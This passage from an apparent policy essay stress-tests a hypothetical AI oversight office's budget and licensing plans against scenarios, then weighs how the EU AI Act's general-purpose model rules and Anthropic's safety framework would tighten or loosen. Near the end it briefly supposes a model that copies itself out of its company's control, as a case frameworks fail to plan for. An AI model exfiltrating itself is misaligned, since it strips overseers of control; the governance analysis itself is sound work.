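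**Budget by yearly vote.** Suppose legislators cut the budget to $15 million after any year in which the danger looked small. This saves $45 million a year when concern fades. But in the hardening scenario, the office has only 40 testers when the incident happens. If the team doubles each year, as in the earlier staffing example, it has 80 in year 4 and 160 in year 5, so licensing starts a year later than in the original plan, at a cost of $3 billion. The yearly vote also fails in the campaign scenario, because legislators who believe the news figure cut the staff who run the licensing system. Licensing then stops in practice from year 4, although the law still requires it.

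The original plan never loses more than $2 billion, while each of the altered plans loses at least $4.9 billion in some scenario. Lempert's team would call the original the more robust plan, though the office with a yearly budget vote does slightly better when concern fades.

### Scenarios the planner did not write

The plan fails so neatly whenever a feature is missing because the same planner invented both the office and the problems it faces. The test can show that a plan fails under conditions somebody has thought of, but not how likely those conditions are or that the plan would survive others. The hole in the ozone layer was not among the futures modellers considered, however many times they ran their calculations.

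Even a large and careful test depends on choices like these. The Colorado analysts took some of their 400 sequences from a collection of 5,600. According to the Bureau of Reclamation, they first removed 996 that seemed implausibly wet, so they would not make the whole set wetter. That was a defensible choice for a drying river, but another analyst might have kept some to test for floods.

The invented office would fail quickly in a scenario missing from the tables, in which a new government wins an election in year 3 and repeals the statute. The budget, the assessor and both rules would disappear, although the evidence had not changed. The planner could reduce the damage by putting the reporting rule in a separate law. The office would also struggle if a danger grew so quickly that a yearly estimate came too late. The Thames plan works because the sea rises slowly enough for a signal to give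 years of warning, which may not be possible with AI.

Planners can improve the test by asking someone who thinks AI is very dangerous and someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated to each describe the scenario they most expect the plan to handle badly. Granger Morgan, who spoke at the 2016 conference, also recommended "red teams", groups that look for ways companies could get around a rule before the rule takes effect.

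Testing one institution's plan also leaves out how others will act. Mengesha proposes a public register in which AI companies, cloud providers, critical infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their plans for given scenarios, including what would make them act and what resources they have set aside. An independent panel with changing membership would write the scenarios. Officials could then see whether two organisations were each relying on the other to act first. Mengesha expects companies to resist because written triggers limit their later choices. To encourage them, he suggests rewarding good plans with easier access to public computing power or government contracts.

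### Questions for a real institution

Few real institutions publish enough figures for a calculation like the one above, but a planner can still put the same scenarios to them as questions:

1. If experts became convinced that the danger was small, which rules would end, and who would have to act?
2. If experts became convinced that it was large, how soon could stricter rules be working?
3. Who decides what the evidence shows, and could someone with a stake in the result change that finding?
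4. How far does opinion have to move before a rule changes, and could ordinary disagreement switch the rule on and off?
5. Which parts would survive a new government or a new chief executive?

**The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models** would probably be slow to loosen. The European Commission can raise the computing threshold or accept that a particular model poses no systemic risk, but none of the rules expire automatically, and the AI Act does not specify what evidence would justify relaxing them. Under the 2024 text, the Commission's first full report on the act is due by August 2029, with further reports every four years.

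The EU could tighten its rules quickly, but only up to a point. The Commission can extend the strictest duties to models below the threshold, and it can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. But the EU has no licensing system for general-purpose models, and creating one would take a new law. Even the 2026 changes to the act, which mostly postponed duties, took about seven months from the Commission's proposal to final approval.

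The rules would hold up fairly well against a campaign because the scientific panel is independent of AI companies. But the Commission decides how to act on the panel's alerts, so a campaign that persuaded the Commission could still succeed. Continued disagreement among experts would do little harm because a model's training computation does not change with their opinions, so the rule has less need for a band. The rules would also survive an election in any one country, since both the European Parliament and the Council must agree to change them.

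**Anthropic's safety framework** has nearly the opposite strengths. The company can tighten or loosen it within weeks, without legislation. Mengesha credits the leading companies' frameworks, including Anthropic's, with clear triggers and named decision-makers. But he finds that they include no planned response for cases that fall between their categories, such as a cyberattack that disrupts safety systems in a biology laboratory, or a model that copies itself out of the company's control but cannot improve itself.

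The framework is weaker against pressure from people with a stake in it, because the company that would pay for a safeguard also decides whether the evidence requires it. The METR staff working inside Anthropic are only a partial check, because they are there at its invitation. Pressure can also come from competitors, as it did when Anthropic weakened its framework in February 2026. The four scenarios would have missed this because they vary only what people believe about the danger.

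A new chief executive could rewrite most of Anthropic's framework, though under California's SB 53 outsiders would at least learn which promise had been dropped and why. A planner would therefore work first on who can loosen the framework's commitments and when changes take effect. For the EU's rules, it is more urgent to specify what evidence would justify loosening them and to draft in advance the stricter law that a serious incident might require.
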